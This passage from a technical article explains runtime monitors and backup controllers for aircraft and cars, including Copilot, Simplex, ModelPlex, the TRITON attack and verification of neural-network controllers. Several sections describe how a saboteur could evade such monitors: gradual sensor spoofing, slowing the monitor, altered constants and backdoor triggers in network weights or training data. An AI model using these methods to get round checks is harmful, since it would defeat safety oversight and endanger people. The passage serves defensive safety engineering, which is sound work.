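| A new value for the constant k | Alarm if the aircraft breaks a rule | No alarm, because the path is the same |
| An addition changed to a subtraction inside an existing block | Alarm if the aircraft breaks a rule | No alarm if the monitor records only jumps |

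Execution monitoring checks a running program against the approved version. It can detect code that an intruder adds after the device has measured its software at start-up, which attestation would miss. But if the programmer put the 4,000-hour condition into altitude hold before approval, the map of permitted paths will include that branch. Volkswagen's engine software would also have passed, because it always followed permitted paths. Sachenbacher and colleagues cite earlier work on attackers who do serious damage without leaving the permitted paths.

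### Out of the intruder's reach

A monitor built into the component it watches can read that component's internal values, but anyone who alters the component can alter the monitor too. Running the monitor as a separate application protects it only if the operating system isolates applications from each other, and the core Flight System does not provide this isolation. Goodloe describes putting Copilot monitors in separate partitions on the kind of operating system that modern airliners use. An intruder who controlled only the altitude-hold component could not then change the monitor, but one who controlled the operating system still could.

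Running the monitor on a separate chip removes that dependence. Copilot can produce hardware designs for FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Sachenbacher and colleagues use tracing circuits already built into many processors, which send a record of the program's jumps to a separate analysis unit. The monitored processor cannot read or change that unit.

Moving the monitor does not protect the data it reads. Copilot reads variables that the flight software has written, so a tampered altitude-hold function could use the true altitude and leave a false one for the monitor. Wiring the altimeter directly to the monitor would prevent this. Using several sensors also gives some protection. In flight tests, Pike and colleagues ran Copilot monitors on four processors, which compared readings from five airspeed sensors. The monitors tolerated one processor that sent random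 values. When the researchers blocked three of the five sensors, the working processors still agreed with one another, but on a wrong value.

Hardware tracing also has limits. The trace can overflow, someone can configure it wrongly, and an attacker with physical access may be able to tamper with it. It also produces so much data that Sachenbacher and colleagues consider continuous checking unrealistic, so they plan to switch it on only when the software monitor detects something suspicious. That saves effort but brings back part of the original weakness, because an intruder who makes the software records look normal will never trigger the hardware check. Continuous tracing may be more practical for a small, repetitive program such as altitude hold than for the multi-core server they have in mind.

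The design they build on can also stop a bad command instead of only reporting it. A buffer outside the processor's control holds each output briefly and releases it only if the monitor has raised no alarm. Altitude hold sends a new command every 20 milliseconds, so the check would have to finish in a small fraction of that time. The control engineers would also have to show that the aircraft remains stable with the added delay.

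## ModelPlex and backup controllers: joining proof to monitoring

If a monitor blocks a dangerous command, something else has to fly the aircraft. In runtime assurance, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup controller, which engineers have good reason to trust, when the main one becomes unsafe. Boeing's geofence did this when it made the helicopter circle instead of crossing the boundary. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed at Carnegie Mellon University, derives the monitor from a mathematical proof. A vehicle that complies with such a monitor stays safe as long as the physical world behaves as the proof assumes.

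### The Simplex design

The usual arrangement is called Simplex, after work by Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s. It has three parts:

| Part | What it does | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Runs the vehicle nearly all the time | Mostly testing, because it may be too complicated to prove |
| Backup controller | Keeps the vehicle safe, even if that means abandoning the mission | Proof or full certification |
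| Switch | Decides which controller's commands reach the actuators | Proof or full certification |

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. A backup cannot prevent a crash when the car is 10 metres from a wall at motorway speed, so the switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. If it happens much earlier, it will keep interrupting a main controller that was working correctly.

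The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, is a well-known working example of a backup controller, with the pilot as the main controller. The system repeatedly computes the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control. In May 2016 it pulled a student pilot out of a steep dive over Arizona, less than 1,000 metres above the ground, after he had passed out in a tight turn. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit it with saving more than ten pilots.

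The developers ranked staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted ordinary low flying. The record is good evidence that a last-moment takeover can work in service, but it covers pilots who were unconscious or disoriented, not sabotage. A saboteur who altered the terrain map could make the system act too late.

The standards body ASTM has turned the idea into guidance. The 2017 edition of its standard F3269 covered only drones. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers aircraft more generally and offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual evidence about how engineers designed a function. This alternative is meant for functions that are very complex, or that a supplier developed outside aviation's normal processes. The runtime-assurance parts must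 still meet ASTM's design-assurance requirements. A manufacturer can therefore concentrate its effort on a few small programs, but those programs also become the most valuable targets for an attacker.

### A proof about braking

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and a controller decides at least every ε seconds whether to accelerate or brake. Quesel and colleagues, in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, work through this problem with a stop sign as the obstacle. KeYmaera is a theorem prover for models that combine software decisions with equations of motion. Their controller may accelerate only if:

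`v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ distance to the obstacle`

Here v is the car's speed, A its greatest acceleration and b the weakest braking that the engineers can rely on. The left side is the distance the car needs if it accelerates until the next decision and then brakes to a stop. Take a speed of 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s:

1. While accelerating for 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2.01 metres.
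2. Its speed rises to 20.2 m/s.
3. Braking from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 × 5), or about 40.8 metres.
4. The total is about 42.8 metres.

The car is allowed to accelerate with 50 metres left, but not with 42. If it brakes immediately at 42 metres, it stops after 40 metres, leaving 2 metres.

The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true from one cycle to the next. Here the invariant is that the car could still stop in time if it braked now, which must be true at the start. If the car brakes, its stopping point does not move, so the invariant remains true. If the car accelerates, the condition above ensures that it can still stop in time at the next decision. The invariant therefore always holds, and the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

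A failed proof can also be informative. When Quesel and colleagues let the car accelerate without restriction, KeYmaera produced a counterexample in which the car ran past the stop sign. The unfinished proof contained a formula almost identical to the missing braking condition.

### Turning the proof into a check

The proof is about a model, and a real car may have worn brakes or a controller that differs from the one in the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, therefore turn the proof into checks that the car makes as it drives:

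| Monitor | What it checks | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the proved model permits the proposed command | The command is unsafe or unproved, so the backup's command replaces it |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change since the last measurements | The proof may no longer apply, so the backup takes over |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the car would stay safe until the next check even if it departed from the model by a stated amount | The margin is too small, so the backup takes over |

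The controller monitor acts when a command would put the invariant at risk, before the invariant fails. Monitoring the invariant itself would be too late, because the proof no longer guarantees that the backup can help once the invariant has failed. Mitsch and Platzer point out a similar problem with monitoring the safety rule directly: once the rule "never hit the obstacle" has failed, it is too late to do anything.

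To build a monitor, ModelPlex starts from a logical statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the present ones. A car could not evaluate this statement quickly because it contains loops and equations of motion, so the theorem prover simplifies it, one proved step at a time, until only arithmetic on measured values is left. For a cruise control, a robot and a speed-limit system, the controller monitors had between 78 and 163 arithmetic and logical operations, and each took the prover less than half a minute to produce. To allow for rounding errors, the monitor can treat each number as a small range and assume the worst value in it.

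Mitsch and Platzer tested the monitors on a simulated water tank that must not overflow. Four seconds into the run, the main controller chose an unsafe inflow. The controller monitor rejected it, and the backup drained the tank. At 12 seconds, they added a small inflow that the model did not include. The model monitor detected this at the next check, two seconds later, and the backup again kept the level safe. A controller monitor alone would have missed the added inflow, because the controller's command was acceptable and only the tank's behavior differed from the model.

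Conventional Simplex systems check the main controller but usually assume that the vehicle matches its model. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors, by contrast, check compliance with the whole model and come with a proof of their own correctness. They also differ from Copilot's monitors, which correctly check whatever rule an engineer writes, even if obeying it is not enough to prevent an accident.

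Someone still has to turn the formula into a program. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to executable code and ran that code on ordinary robot hardware. They used three theorem provers, partly so that one could check the foundations of another. The proofs still assume that the physical surroundings match the model, and the monitors check this assumption during operation.

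### A command from a sabotaged controller

The controller monitor examines the measurements and the proposed command, so it does not matter who wrote the main controller or what triggers its bad behaviour. Suppose a saboteur has programmed the car to accelerate towards any obstacle once it has been in service for 4,000 hours. The trigger fires at 20 m/s, with 50 metres left:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) | Monitor's response |
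|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | Lets the command through |
| 0.1 | 20.2 | 48.0 | 43.6 | Lets the command through |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 44.5 | Lets the command through |
| 0.3 | 20.6 | 43.9 | 45.3 | Replaces it with braking |

The car stops about 1.5 metres short.

### What the monitor lets through

A saboteur can still do harm without breaking the rule. The main controller could brake hard on a motorway with nothing ahead and a lorry close behind, and a monitor that considers only obstacles ahead would accept the command. The controller could also keep the car from moving, or waste fuel. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, for example, would have passed any monitor designed to prevent collisions.

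False sensor data are more dangerous because they can defeat the rule the monitor enforces. In Mitsch and Platzer's *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the guarantee applies when the monitoring formula is true of the current sensor measurements. If an attacker makes a distance of 42 metres read as 52, the monitor will let the car accelerate. The model monitor offers some protection, since a car closing at 20 m/s cannot suddenly be 10 metres further from a stationary obstacle. But the attacker could introduce the error gradually. If the true distance falls by 2 metres in each 0.1-second cycle and the forged reading falls by 1.9, each change may lie within the error the model must tolerate, yet after ten seconds the reading is 10 metres too high.

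The monitor also has to run on time. Suppose other software slows it to one check a second, but its formula still contains ε = 0.1. It lets the car accelerate when the obstacle is 50 metres away. By the next check, the car is travelling at 22 m/s with 29 metres left and needs more than 48 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. With the correct value of ε, the monitor would have required a gap of 69.4 metres before letting the car accelerate.

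Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, calculates similar margins for vehicles that drive close together and exchange their positions by radio. In one example, the gap between vehicles must never fall below 3 metres but can close at up to 8.5 m/s, and the following vehicle updates its information every 0.3 seconds. The gap can shrink by 2.55 metres between updates, so the vehicle has to act at 5.55 metres. A transmission delay of 0.1 seconds adds another 0.85 metres to that threshold. An attacker who congests the radio channel and stretches the delay to 0.5 seconds uses up 3.4 metres that the designers had not allowed for.

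An attacker can also target the constants in the formula. If the monitor assumes b = 5 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 4, because someone has either weakened the brakes or raised b from 4 to 5, a car that starts braking at 20 m/s with 42 metres left will still be doing 8 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. The model monitor would detect that the car was slowing less than it should, but by then the backup could only keep braking.

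### TRITON and the plant's last line of defence

In 2017 attackers used malware known as TRITON or TRISIS to tamper with the backup itself, the Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safety controller is separate from the controllers that run the process. It monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature, and shuts equipment down if they pass a dangerous limit. It therefore acts as both switch and backup, and its safe action, shutting down, is very simple. Stuxnet altered ordinary control logic, but TRITON attacked the equipment meant to limit the damage when ordinary control fails.

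The attackers got into the engineering computer that staff used to program the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key that could block changes over the network, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. TRITON sent the controllers a program in the manufacturer's format. That program used a firmware flaw to install a backdoor in the controller's memory that would let the attackers read or change what the controller was running.

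Triconex controllers have three processors that run the same program and vote on the result. The vote gives no protection if an intruder loads the same altered code into all three. In August 2017 some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their processors and shut down part of the plant, as designed, which led investigators to the malware. The attackers probably made a mistake, since the shutdown drew attention to access they had worked to hide.

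Nobody has established what the attackers planned to do next. They could have caused needless shutdowns, or disabled the protection and then driven the process into a dangerous state. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

A proof of the original safety program would not have helped, and attestation at start-up could have missed code added in memory. Turning the key would have blocked the attackers' method. If ModelPlex's monitor ran on a controller with the same weaknesses, an attacker could replace its formula with one that is always true. The monitor and the backup therefore need the strongest protection in the whole design, and nobody should be able to change them remotely.

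### Learned controllers

A neural network computes its output using weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the results look good. A small network has hundreds of weights and a large one has billions. The code that applies them is short and general, so a few tests can exercise all of it, just as a test in one altitude band could complete coverage of the altered table of k. But nearly all the behaviour depends on the weights, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement. Someone who tampers with the training data or the finished weights can add a trigger, such as a certain sticker on a road sign, that a reviewer could not expect to find by reading the weights.

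Neural-network verification searches a stated range of inputs for any that make the network break a stated rule. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer combined it with ModelPlex in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025). Their network drove a simulated car in a single motorway lane by braking, holding its speed or accelerating. They looked for situations in which a crash was still avoidable but the network chose an action the ModelPlex monitor would reject. If there were none, the network could safely drive without a monitor.

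They trained two networks, the second in a simulator where other cars made emergency stops more often:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Regions of unsafe choices that verification found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time taken | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

The second column is more worrying because that network had driven 1,000 times without a crash but still made unsafe choices in thousands of regions. When the researchers started simulations from those regions, they recorded 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. A few of the crashes they examined came from the simulator's coarse time steps, but almost all remained when they used finer ones. The first network's problem was that cars in the standard simulator rarely brake hard, so it had almost no experience of hard braking.

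Adding a monitor to the first network, without retraining it, cut the number of crashes from 996 to zero in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, all starting from states where a crash was avoidable. One version of the monitor replaced an unsafe choice with the backup's action, while the other took the network's most preferred safe action. Both scored equally well on the simulator's overall measure of driving.

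None of these networks had been sabotaged. If one had a trigger that made it accelerate towards a braking car, verification could in principle find it as one more unsafe region, but an analyst would have no obvious way to tell it apart from the 11,059 that came from ordinary training. Verification would be much more useful against tampering if the untampered network had no unsafe regions.

The work also shows that a car can respond wrongly to a correct command the monitor has approved. In the controllers supplied with the original challenge, "brake" lowered the target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. This was a mismatch between the written specification and the simulator, but a saboteur could produce the same effect by altering the software between the monitor and the engine. The monitor should therefore check the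 command as close to the actuators as possible.

A full model monitor could detect that the car was speeding up when it should have been slowing down. Prebet and colleagues had to relax that check for the second kind of monitor because the simulator deviated from their model so often that the protection would have been inactive most of the time. A manufacturer might be tempted to do the same after too many false alarms, and each relaxation lets an attacker do more without being detected.

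### How far network verification reaches in 2026

The second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, the small units that combine the weights and inputs. Prebet and colleagues had shrunk it because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with network size. Its inputs were the positions and speeds of a few cars, so the search did not cover errors in turning a camera image into those numbers, such as errors caused by a trigger on a road sign.

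Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that verifying large general-purpose models directly runs into severe scaling problems, and that correct behaviour is hard to specify. Engineers can state a minimum distance between two cars exactly, but they have no comparable formula for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. AI's recent success in writing proofs does not remove this difficulty of specification. They propose keeping such models out of direct control, making them pass information through explicit interfaces that other software can check, and putting a Simplex arrangement around the learned controller.

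Aviation engineers had reached a similar view earlier. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the first edition of ASTM's standard to a learned component. Its approach relies on the surrounding design to keep safety from being affected by any unexpected behaviour the component may still have. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German aerospace centre DLR, explain the reasoning behind a later revision of the standard.

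A regulator can assess a small monitor and backup controller with methods it already accepts, and the manufacturer can retrain the network without a new proof, provided the limits and the vehicle stay the same. This works best where a simple safe action exists. A car can usually stop, but an airliner in cloud near mountains needs a backup that can navigate, and that backup will be harder to verify.

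### EASA's current position

EASA divides AI in aviation into four levels. At level 0, AI processes information without any link to a decision. At level 1 it assists people, and at level 2 it can act under human oversight. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time, and would include a learned controller that flies an aircraft by itself.

The agency published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025. They cover levels 1 and 2 and, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, leave reinforcement learning for later. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, is commonly used for controllers, including those in the motorway study. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*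 that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation.

On 3 June 2026 EASA also released its latest technical guidance as a draft concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and level 3. The draft is open to consultation, so a manufacturer cannot yet treat it as a settled route to approval. In the meantime EASA can work case by case. According to its 2023 roadmap, it was already applying earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions.

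In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) accepts that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully through a chain of requirements, as they would for conventional software. EASA asks for evidence about how the developer selected, labelled and protected the training data, which bears directly on hidden triggers. The paper does not prescribe Simplex or any other architecture, but EASA asks how people would override the system and recover from a failure, and how an operator would detect cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour in service. A runtime monitor could supply part of the answer for a learned version of altitude hold.
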